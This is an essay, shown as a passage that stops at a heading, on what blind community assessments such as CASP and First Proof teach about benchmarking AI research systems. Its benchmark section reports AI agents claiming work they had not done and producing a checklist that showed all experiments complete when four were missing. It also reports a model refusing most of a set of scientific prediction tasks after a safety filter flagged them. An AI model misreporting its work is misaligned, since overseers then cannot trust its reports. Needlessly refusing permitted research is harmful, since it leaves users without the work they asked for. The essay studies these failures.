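# What blind community assessments in science teach about evaluating automated research

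## Blind assessment and the problem of judging AI research claims

A blind assessment is a test in which participants answer before the correct answers are public, and other people judge the answers. The best-known scientific example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured, or is about to measure, but has not published. They invite research groups to compute those shapes, and outside experts compare the results with the measurements. Other fields, from genetics to crystallography, run similar tests. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished theorems. Howlett (2026) reported in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that the project grew out of frustration with AI companies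 announcing mathematical results without showing how they had obtained them.

### Successes without a list of failures

The largest such announcement so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an internal model that the public cannot use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted 722 papers into 372 groups, one for each problem, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers solve 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width before.

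The mathematics is impressive, but judging the system that produced it also requires knowing how often it succeeds. It succeeded in 372 of 4,000 attempts, a rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only complete solutions count. Readers can calculate these rates because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. It had not done so in August, when it published solutions to ten problems at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Without that number, readers could not tell whether the system had solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

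Even the 9% is hard to interpret. Leech and colleagues compare it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the model may have had less computing power for each one. The October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

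Terence Tao, a mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, made the general complaint in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Evidence of this kind, he observed, has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that introduces a test on open problems, list the four shortcomings he named and add a fifth:

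1. Selective reporting. Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody outside can work out a success rate.
2. Undisclosed cost. The number of attempts and the computing power behind a result often remain private.
3. Human help. The users are often mathematically sophisticated, and without the prompts nobody can tell how far their insight steered the search.
4. Contamination, which is the presence of a problem's answer, or something close to it, in a model's training data or in the sources it can search.
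5. No comparison across models. Different systems rarely face the same problems, so it remains unclear which is better, or when AI first became able to prove a given result.

OpenAI's October release does better on this list than its August one because it comes with a rough denominator and allows a rough estimate of cost. Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would leave little room for human steering. But Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and no outsider can run the model or compare it with a rival. They also found that 42% of the results come with a complete formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer program can check every step. A formal proof shows that the theorem it states is true,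 but it doesn't fix any of the five shortcomings, since a correct proof can come after any number of failures, at any cost and with any amount of help.

Contamination is hard to judge because it comes in degrees. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Further along, it recombines published techniques in a way that would count as respectable research if a human did it, and experts may need some time to decide which of the two has happened. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a controlled test (fixed problems, a fixed budget, no human guidance, and the same conditions for every model) removes every shortcoming on the list except contamination. Only the choice of problems can remove that. They choose unsolved problems. The alternative, which makes an assessment blind, is to choose problems that somebody has solved but whose solutions have been kept secret.

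A secret answer gives judges something to compare an entry against, and it shows that the problem can be solved and roughly how hard the solution is. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out, in the case of First Proof, that few problems have such answers, and those that do may be too easy for the best current systems. Structural biologists have faced a version of this problem for thirty years.

### How CASP began

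A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Its function largely depends on that shape. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and the arrangement of its atoms in space is its structure. Biologists can read a sequence cheaply from a gene, but measuring a structure can take months or years of laboratory work using X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. A program that computed the structure from the sequence would save much of that work and help design drugs.

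By the early 1990s there were many programs for predicting protein structure, and their users had come to distrust claims about how well they performed. Gu and Bourne, in *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*, trace CASP in part to this distrust. The claims could be over-optimistic without anyone being dishonest. A developer who tests a program on structures that are already public can keep adjusting it until it reproduces them, and will naturally publish the examples that came out well. Such tests reveal little about how well the program will predict a structure nobody has seen.

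In 1994 the structural biologist John Moult argued that only a blind experiment could show how well the programs worked. Participants would receive the sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. The first round had three categories of problem, which assessors judged and reported on separately. In comparative modelling, participants started from the known structure of a related protein. In threading, they compared a sequence with a library of known shapes to see which it fitted. In ab initio prediction, they worked without a template.

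Gu and Bourne add that even a prediction of limited accuracy can be useful, provided the user knows what to expect. The purpose of assessment was therefore to show users how reliable the methods were, as well as to find a winner. A biologist deciding whether to trust a computed structure needs to know how often the method goes wrong, and on what sort of protein. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a week reading a machine's proof needs much the same kind of information.

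### One round, from sequence to conference

A round is one cycle of problems, entries, judging and publication. The seventeenth, CASP17, ran through 2026. Registration opened on 31 March. Until 10 July, laboratories could offer proteins (and other large molecules, such as RNA) whose structures they expected to determine soon (CASP, 2026). The organisers call each one they accept a target. Under the CASP call for targets, the data must stay out of papers, preprints, public databases and conference materials until the modelling is over.

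The organisers released the first sequences in the week of 27 April and planned to release the last by 31 July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, targets go out on working days at about half past nine in the morning, California time. Up to three go to the automatic servers, programs that must answer without human intervention, and usually one or two go to the expert groups, whose members may use their judgement. Servers usually have 72 hours to respond, and expert groups have two weeks. Each may submit up to five models (computed structures) of a target.

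Proteins often work in clusters, and the organisers released each cluster target twice. Participants first worked without the stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain in the cluster, and then tried again with it. The organisers did this to make the test more realistic. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that earlier rounds had always supplied the stoichiometry, though a working biologist may not have it.

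Modelling was due to end on 31 August, although the CASP website lists the season as over by 11 September. Laboratories had until 1 September to submit their measured structures. Outside experts, with a separate person or team for each category, then compared the entries with the measurements. The comparison was scheduled for August to October. These assessors may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and participants may not write to them directly.

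In November the organisers invited talks from the groups with the most accurate models and from those with the most interesting methods. A group that had not filed a description of its method could not speak. The conference followed in Rome around 30 November. The numerical results were due online shortly before it, and a special issue of a scientific journal was to follow.

Publishing all of the results matters more than the ceremony. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Xinhua news agency on 30 November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported that a Chinese team had won several first places. Their information came from one of the team's two institutions, and they listed only the team's victories. This is ordinary selective reporting again, but CASP publishes every group's predictions and scores on its website, including the failures, so anyone who doubts the headline can check it.

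CASP is a large undertaking. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries sent in over 128,000 submissions using 200 methods, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The assessors judged them on 101 targets, with well over a thousand submissions per target. The targets came from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries, about two per laboratory group on average. Sixteen rounds have produced about 1,300 targets, roughly 80 a round. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP had 269 registered groups, 195 expert groups and 74 servers.

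Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the early rounds of CASP tested whether the methods were any use at all, while recent ones mostly test how near the field is to doing without experiments. Much of that change came with AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in the 2020 round. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) give CASP a good share of the credit for AlphaFold. They see CASP's critical contribution as a clearly posed problem with a consistent evaluation, which mobilised a whole research community.

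That is plausible, but RNA structure prediction is a difficult case for it. RNA modellers have had blind challenges for years, and a CASP category since 2022, yet in 2024 almost all their entries were still poor when no related structure was available as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that the public archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so learning systems have little to train on. If they are right, a good assessment can measure progress and direct effort, but it cannot make up for a lack of data. A benchmark alone may therefore not be enough to bring about good automated research.

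### Related assessments and First Proof

Several other blind assessments resemble CASP. CAPRI, the Critical Assessment of PRotein Interactions, tests predictions of how proteins bind to one another and now judges protein complexes jointly with CASP. CAFA (for functional annotation) tests predictions of what proteins do, and its organisers wait for new laboratory findings to accumulate before they score the answers. CAGI concerns the effects of genetic variants, and *Register now, CAGI conference, December 6-8, 2025* (Andreoletti, 2025) lists challenges ranging from single genes such as BARD1 to scores that estimate a person's inherited risk of disease. The DREAM challenges pose problems in systems biology and medicine and score the answers on data the organisers withhold. SAMPL tests calculations of physical quantities that matter in drug design, such as how tightly a small molecule binds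 to its host. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre organises the crystal structure blind tests, in which chemists receive the diagram of a molecule and predict how it packs into a crystal.

First Proof is the nearest equivalent for AI in mathematics. A non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, now runs it, with the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams as public contacts. It held three rounds in 2026, each with ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published solutions to. The first began in February, when Abouzaid and colleagues (2026) posted the questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try, and there was no formal grading. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some solutions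 nearly impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell how much the AI had done alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had sometimes suggested to its model which earlier strategies to retry, and Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the rules forbade this. For the second round, with results in June, the organisers therefore ran four AI systems themselves and had expert referees grade the proofs. In the third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, thirty reviewers met on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised solutions, and the results appeared on 14 October. Four of the five systems were harnesses, which are software that calls one or more AI models many times to attempt a task and check the work. The next round is due in the first half of January 2027.

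A benchmark of AI research could copy four of CASP's practices. Blind targets keep the answers out of the training data. Independent assessors judge the results, so participants don't grade their own work. Defined categories prevent success on single proteins from being mistaken for success on RNA. Comparability between rounds, which organisers can get by running an unchanged method (an anchor system) every time, lets observers distinguish better systems from easier targets. However, none of the four deals with cost, and CASP controls human help only through its separate track for servers, because participants use whatever computers and expertise they have. A benchmark of AI research has to look beyond CASP for ways to handle cost and human help.

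## Deciding what kinds of research to test

CASP's assessors report on each category separately because users would learn little from a single average over very different proteins. Suppose one program is nearly perfect on proteins with a well-studied relative and useless on all others, while a second is mediocre on everything. Both could have the same average, so a biologist couldn't use it to choose between them. The average would also rise if laboratories happened to offer more easy proteins the next time.

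### Sorting proteins by difficulty

Within the category for single proteins, CASP has sorted targets further by difficulty. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues list the four classes of CASP14, the 2020 round:

- TBM-Easy, for template-based modelling. A related protein has a known structure, and a program can use it as a template without much trouble.
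- TBM-Hard. Related structures exist, but building a model from them is more difficult.
- FM/TBM. Known structures bear only a remote resemblance to the target.
- FM, for free modelling. Nobody can detect any relationship to a known structure.

The class depends on how much the target resembles proteins that biologists have already measured, not on how well the participants did, so it is an independent estimate of how hard the target should be.

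The assessors also had to decide what counts as one item. Large proteins often consist of several domains, which are parts that fold more or less independently. If a program computes two domains correctly but sets them at the wrong angle, a comparison of the whole protein gives a low score even though both domains are correct. CASP14 received 52 measured structures in time for the assessment. The organisers separated clusters into single chains, and one protein of 2,180 amino acids into its domains, which made 68 targets in total. They then split the targets into domains, compared how well the methods had done on the domains singly and in combination, and used this comparison to group the domains into 96 evaluation units, the items that received scores. CASP14 separately assessed how the domains fitted together in ten targets, so errors in arrangement were still assessed there.

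The 2020 results made the four classes almost redundant. CASP scores the backbone of a model from 0 to 100 by how closely it follows the measured structure. Above 50 the overall fold is usually right, and measurement errors make scores much above 90 unlikely. In earlier rounds the best scores fell sharply as targets got harder. In 2020 the best models scored at least 90 on all TBM-Easy targets and about 30% of free-modelling targets, and at least 80 on three quarters of free-modelling targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the divisions were "no longer very relevant". They were also unsure whether the remaining gap came from the programs. Laboratories tend to measure proteins without known relatives least precisely, so errors in the reference structures may account for some of it.

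Research problems can be sorted in a similar way, by their resemblance to published results rather than to known structures. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that, for seven of their ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable proof. The systems did best where a problem resembled something in the literature. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by translating a proof that its contributor had already published for a similar question. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The overall score of seven out of ten combines familiar and unfamiliar problems, so a reader who wants to know whether AI can handle unfamiliar mathematics needs separate results for each kind.

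A benchmark designer could therefore label each problem by its distance from the nearest published result. The designer has to assign the label before the test, because a difficulty class based on the scores would be circular. Assigning it also takes some skill. First Proof's organisers tried to remove any candidate problem that a nearby proof would settle, but they missed the geometry problem.

### Opening and closing categories

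*New prediction categories in CASP15* (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers dropped three categories after CASP14. In contact prediction, participants computed which pairs of amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. In refinement, they tried to improve a rough starting model. In the third category, they estimated the accuracy of other people's models of single proteins.

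CASP's organisers introduced the refinement category in 2008 because they expected methods that learn from known structures to hit a limit, after which physical simulation would have to take over. That expectation proved wrong when AlphaFold2, which learns from known structures, directly produced more accurate structures than anyone obtained by refining. Only four refinement methods in CASP14 improved their starting models on average.

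Accuracy estimation had a different problem, because its scores made the methods look better than they were. By CASP's measure, the best methods could usually pick out a model close to the best available. During the pandemic, the CASP community tried the methods on ten coronavirus proteins whose structures nobody knew, and they hardly agreed on which models were good. Laboratories later measured the structures of two of the ten. AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate, but only one method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one of the proteins. A category can thus run for years, with 70 methods entered in the latest round, and still mislead people about how well its methods would work in practice.

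A lack of progress is a poor reason to drop a category, at least if the problem still matters. The accuracy of contact prediction stayed near 20% from 2000 to 2014, and an impatient organiser might well have given up on it. It then rose to almost 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018, and the new methods contributed to that year's jump in the accuracy of whole predicted structures. The organisers closed the category only once programs could compute the whole structure accurately.

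New categories have started small. For CASP15, in 2022, the organisers consulted their advisory board and surveyed the modellers. They then ran pilots on RNA, complexes of proteins with small molecules (ligands), the accuracy of models of protein clusters, and ensembles (the sets of alternative shapes that one molecule can take). For RNA they worked with RNA-Puzzles, an existing blind challenge that had evaluated 22 problems in twelve years and had about ten regular participants. The first joint round had 12 targets and 25 groups.

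Even a pilot requires a lot of preparation. The usual file format for proteins could not reliably record the chemical bonds in a ligand, so the organisers had to devise another. The usual scores did not measure how the bases of an RNA molecule pair up, and counting only the standard pairs was not enough. In one example, a model with every standard pair correct was badly misshapen, while another that missed 7% of them was much closer to the measured structure.

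In 2026 the organisers went further and chose the categories of CASP17 for their difficulty. They added immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, which CASP describes as "a major failure area" for current deep learning methods. They kept single proteins only if they were of a difficult type, such as those in cell membranes. The call for targets tells laboratories that CASP probably doesn't want a structure that AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, can model well.

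As well as the failure of existing methods, CASP considered that immune complexes matter for medicine and that two approaches in recent rounds had looked promising. Its practice suggests opening a category when methods fail, success would be useful and somebody has a plausible way forward, and closing it when a better method has made the task unnecessary.

A drawback of this rule is that the headline subject keeps changing. In 2020 it was single proteins, in 2022 protein complexes, and in 2026 the cases that remain difficult. Someone who sees high scores in one round and low scores in a later one may think the programs have got worse. The organisers admit that good targets also become harder to find. And once they pick targets because AlphaFold3 does poorly on them, the scores no longer show how often a program will work on an ordinary protein, which was one of the things CASP was meant to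 tell its users. The organisers of an AI research benchmark that follows the same rule should state with every result how they chose the problems.

### Six kinds of research task

A protein target in CASP has a definite answer that a laboratory has measured and a computer can compare with an entry. Research tasks share these properties to varying degrees. The table starts with the tasks most like a CASP target.

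| Task | What the participant submits | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a measured result | A ranking or a number | A laboratory measurement |
| Repeating a known finding | An analysis and a report | A published study |
| Improving a measured quantity | A program, model or design | The best earlier score |
| Choosing experiments | Plans that someone else carries out | The score that the experiments lead to |
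| Proving a stated claim | A proof | The rules of logic, with a human proof as a guide |
| Writing an open-ended paper | A paper with its code and records | Conditions that an expert has set |

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 116 tasks of the first kind, in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In one, the agent receives thirteen versions of a chemical reaction that differ only in one additive, and ranks them by how much product it expects each to yield. It has up to eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor, and supervised access to the web. A program then computes the Spearman correlation between the submitted and measured rankings, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. A hundred tasks come from recent papers, and the rules forbid agents to look up the answers. The other 16 come from unpublished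 laboratory work and are blind in the same sense as CASP targets.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score on the public tasks, 0.478, but it refused 56 of the 100 tasks, including every one in medicine, because its provider's safety filter flagged them as a biological risk. GPT-6 Astra answered every task and scored 0.431. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of the pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the unpublished tasks, twelve of the thirteen systems did better than chance, but 16 tasks were too few to show which system was best.

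The property to be predicted may be a better basis for categories than the subject. In one unpublished task, all thirteen systems accurately ranked a set of battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. In another, they had to rank the same electrolytes by the range of voltage they withstand, and no system scored above 0.07 and the worst scored −0.55. Averaging the two tasks in a single "electrolytes" category would have hidden this difference. Dividing tasks by discipline would not have helped much either, since Tu and colleagues found no detectable difference in difficulty among their four fields, while average scores on single tasks ranged from −0.16 to 0.70.

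When the task is to repeat a known finding, a published study replaces the measurement. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in ten fields. The agent receives a question, the raw data and some related papers, but not the paper that answered the question. It analyses the data and writes a report, which a language model scores against a weighted list of the hidden paper's main results. A score of 50 means the report is as good as the paper, and a higher score means its evidence is stronger. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5.

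That model dates from February 2026, and others have since outperformed it. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of a newer set of 70 scientific workflows. The two figures are not comparable, because one measures quality and the other counts finished tasks, but neither suggests that agents can repeat scientific work reliably.

A published study is also a weaker reference answer than a measured structure. Most failures in *ResearchClawBench* were departures from the original paper's methods, evidence or central finding. Many of these must have been mistakes, but a competent scientist might also analyse the same data differently and reach a sound conclusion. The test isn't blind either, because a model may have been trained on the paper. The judge gave the reports of all seven agents more than 70 out of 100 for professionalism, so a reader who went by presentation would have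 rated them far higher than their content deserved.

When the task is to improve a measured quantity, there is no reference answer, only a score to beat. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Apodex Discovery* that their system beat the best published results by 7% on four virus-shell design tasks. Their company built both the system and the test, which independent assessment is meant to prevent. But an advantage of such tasks over CASP's is that the organisers can keep the category open after AI overtakes the human experts, as long as better scores remain possible.

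Its drawback is that the score doesn't separate good ideas from good programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two, much as CASP splits a large protein before scoring it. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but writes no code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs and runs the experiments. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and each allows 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

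Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at an average cost of $282 a run compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary greatly across them.

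It is harder to tell whether the model also had new ideas. A language model classified 540 of the systems' final submissions by novelty and found none with a component that was missing from the literature. But it found none among the human submissions either, so the lack of inventions may be due more to the tasks than to AI. The tasks also provide a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, measured against experts who could see the score. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

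The task in First Proof, proving a stated claim, resembles CASP in that somebody holds a secret answer, but a correct proof may look nothing like that answer. In the second round, one system impressed the referees by solving a problem about random differential equations by a different route from the human solution. The referees had to check the argument itself, because they couldn't judge its correctness by how closely it matched the reference proof.

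An open-ended paper is the least like a protein structure, because nobody has the answer yet. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and say what a successful one would have to contain. The 15 resulting projects are in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each project, an agent receives the original paper with its code and data, does the work on a computer, and submits a new paper with its own code and logs. A language model then checks whether the code and logs support the new paper, whether the submission is complete, and whether the results meet the scientist's conditions.

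Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed all three checks. The first check eliminated 114. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Some of this was familiar carelessness. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a series of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched the runs, and then based its checklist on that program, so the checklist showed 41 out of 41 experiments complete.

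The zero needs some qualification, because a single unmet condition fails a paper. GPT-6 Astra, which did best, satisfied 98% of the conditions on honesty and 84% of those on content. Nobody has carried out these projects before, so some of the scientists' demands may be impossible to meet. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, and CASP would not let a participant assess its own category. Even so, the check on honesty is worth copying, because readers of a paper have to trust that the work happened as described. CASP has less need of such a check, because a computed structure can be compared with the measurement however the participant arrived at it.

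### What no category covers yet

None of these benchmarks lets an AI system run experiments in a physical laboratory. Tu and colleagues use laboratory results, but the agent only predicts them.

A more serious gap is that a person supplies the question every time. Lee and colleagues did this on purpose, because if an agent chooses its own question and writes a weak paper, the judge cannot tell whether the idea or the execution was poor. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Yet according to *First Proof*, most of the important work in modern research lies in finding the right question and the framework in which to answer it. Its example is the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about such spaces and Richard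 Hamilton had invented equations for how they change shape. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no "concrete proposals" for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

The nearest thing to such a test is Anthropic's TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A high score means that a model shares the researchers' taste, but the researchers may be wrong about which project would succeed, and the only way to find out is to carry out both.

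A patient organiser could let the field judge research questions, much as CAFA does with predictions of protein function, by sealing a set of questions proposed by people and AI systems and checking some years later which had proved fruitful. But a good question that nobody takes up leaves no evidence that it was good, whereas a protein's function can be discovered by anyone who looks for it.

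## Finding problems whose answers are still secret

A blind assessment needs solved problems whose answers are still unpublished. CASP finds about 80 every round because structural biologists measure proteins anyway, to learn how they work or how a drug might attach to them. CASP only asks the laboratories to wait a few weeks before publishing, so its organisers never pay for the measurements, the most expensive part of the test.

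They can also publish the question without giving away the answer, because nobody can tell a protein's shape just by looking at its sequence. In other fields, the question can reveal part of the answer. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof that some number is the smallest possible reveals the number, and finding it may have been half the work.

### How CASP gets its targets

In the early rounds, the organisers asked crystallography and NMR groups around the world for targets. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, recall that this took a lot of work, because a group could typically offer only one protein, and some groups did not finish in time. Structural genomics projects, which measured proteins in bulk, made this easier by supplying more than half of the targets in 2004 and nearly all in CASP7, the 2006 round.

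For the largest of these projects, the organisers arranged for the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, to withhold finished structures for three weeks after laboratories deposited them, while participants made their predictions. No target from this source could fail for lack of a structure, and leaks, a particular problem in 2004, became rare. *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* reports that the organisers received over 150 sequences and selected 104. They had wanted 100 targets for years but had never reached that number.

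A laboratory with a target for CASP17 could fill in a web form, send an email, or tick a box marked "CASP target" when depositing its structure. CASP takes only structures that somebody has determined or is about to determine, and directs biologists who just want a protein modelled to public servers. In return for targets, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in the special journal issue, and they may keep their data confidential after the assessment. CASP planned to release 50 to 100 targets over 13 weeks. It accepts no models from servers or expert groups after their deadlines, which fall at 9 a.m. California time.

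Each extra question about a target takes up more of the time a laboratory is willing to keep it secret. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* reports that the organisers released clusters twice for the first time that year, but only when the laboratory could spare the time. Kryshtafovych, one of CASP's organisers, described a schedule of two weeks without the stoichiometry, two weeks with it, and a final week in which participants could use a shared library of 8,040 computed models per target. A cluster that went through all three stages had to stay secret for five weeks.

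### Leaks and missing structures

If a structure becomes public too early, the organisers cancel the target. In 2006 they used a program to check newly released structures and identify which targets to drop. The figures for three rounds show how often this happens and how often targets fail for other reasons.

| Round | Targets released | No structure in time | Answer public too early | Other cancellations |
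|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | 104 | 2 | 4 | 3, because the measured structure was poor |
| CASP15 (2022) | 98 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CASP16 (2024) | 103 | 3 | 2 | 2, in the first stage only |

CASP has lost at most 4% of its targets to leaks, and in the two recent rounds more targets failed because the organisers never received the structure. The 2022 figures come from *Protein target highlights in CASP15*. The organisers usually have 40–50% of the structures when laboratories propose the targets. In 2024 they had only about 20%, and the last structure came on 15 September, after the modelling had ended. Both leaks that year were preprints. The two cancellations in the first stage were due to a wrong sequence and an accidental disclosure of the stoichiometry. The organisers also re-released five drug-like molecules whose chemistry they had described incorrectly.

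An assessment with a hundred targets can lose nine of them without much harm, but one with only ten problems needs spare problems. Leaks are also easier to detect in structural biology, because nearly every structure ends up in the same archive, which a program can watch. No program can watch all the ways a theorem might leak, which include seminars, theses and conversations with chatbots.

### Other ways to hide an answer

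An organiser can also collect predictions before anyone knows the answer. CASP tried this with protein function in 2004, and Moult and colleagues write that a lack of experimental data complicated the first evaluation, though a clearer picture emerged later. CAFA's organisers publish many protein sequences, close entries on a fixed date, and wait some months while biologists elsewhere continue their experiments. They then score the predictions for proteins that have gained new experimental evidence. In the first CAFA, they could score predictions for 866 of more than 48,000 proteins.

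CAFA's answers can't leak because they don't exist yet when predictions are submitted. But the organisers don't control which proteins biologists study, so the scored proteins are not a fair sample of those released. The evidence is also incomplete. An experiment that finds one function of a protein doesn't rule out others, so a prediction that counts as wrong this year may turn out to be right.

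CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, tests methods of finding molecules that might become drugs, and it pays for new experiments to get the answers. The organisers name a protein, each team picks up to about a hundred purchasable compounds that it expects to bind to the protein, and a laboratory buys and tests them. Teams with a promising compound then choose similar ones for a second test. This design suits open-ended research because a team can get credit for an answer that nobody had thought of. It is expensive, though, since the laboratory's work grows with every team that enters. The laboratory also doesn't test compounds that no team picked, so nobody learns how many good ones all the teams missed.

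Keeping one set of problems private and testing every new system on it takes far fewer resources than finding new problems each time. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) compare such benchmarks with one-time challenges for programs that simulate matter atom by atom. They observe that as more people use a benchmark, its test items become more likely to end up in the training data of later programs, usually by accident. They want every benchmark to have a planned date for renewal or retirement. The test items of a one-time challenge cannot be in the training data, although similar items can be. Because such challenges are hard to organise and take a lot of resources, Behler and colleagues recommend using both.

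When the answer to a single-use target leaks, somebody usually notices. If a laboratory posts a preprint revealing a protein's structure, the organisers cancel that protein and the rest of the round is unaffected. A leak can compromise a whole reusable set at once, with rising scores as the only sign. To test a commercial model, the organiser has to send it the questions, which the company may keep. Sometimes a company has had access to more than the questions, as OpenAI did with problems in the otherwise private FrontierMath.

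Repeated testing distorts the results even if the problems never leak. A developer might test 20 versions of a system on the same 100 hidden problems. If each version has an even chance of solving any given problem, the scores will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the best will typically be about 59. If the developer reports that score, the extra nine points are luck, and we should expect the same version to solve 50 of 100 new problems. Single-use targets prevent this because nobody gets a second try at them.

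Once a round is over, its problems become an ordinary public benchmark. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used the ten problems from First Proof's October round this way. Its team ran a harness offline and removed the contributors' comments from the input, so the system had no access to the intended answers. Such a test can be informative for a model whose training ended before October 2026, but later models may have been trained on the solutions.

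### How First Proof collects theorems

Mathematicians, like structural biologists, solve problems for their own reasons and often take months to publish. For its second round, First Proof asked them for problems that need an unusual idea. Each problem had to have a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, a contributor's account, reports around 20 candidates.

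The contributors had to keep their problems away from AI systems, except under zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store what users send. They also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Each wrote a complete proof and a statement that outlined the argument, explained what was new in it, and said how hard the problem was. They wrote these statements, to be published with the results, before the test so that nobody could decide afterwards that a problem had been easy because a machine had solved it.

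From 23 to 30 April the contributors tried their problems on several versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could understand the problem, whether a standard approach would solve it, and whether a proof in the literature came close enough to settle it. They discarded two candidates. A model had reduced one directly to a published result, and the contributor withdrew the other after a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.

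A single expert suggested by the contributor then checked each human proof, and some contributors revised theirs. This check matters because the human proof is the reference answer. If it contained a mistake, the referees might reject a correct machine proof for disagreeing with it. The organisers chose ten problems for the benchmark and a few more for a public experiment, aiming to balance fields, places and difficulty.

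The statements of difficulty were a poor guide to which problems would be hard for AI. Larry Guth estimated that he had spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on the metric geometry problem that none of the four systems solved. The problem about random differential equations, which one system solved, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. The estimates of difficulty for humans were also uncertain. Two contributors had needed several days for a problem in computability theory, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved it in a few hours.

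### The Möbius band problem

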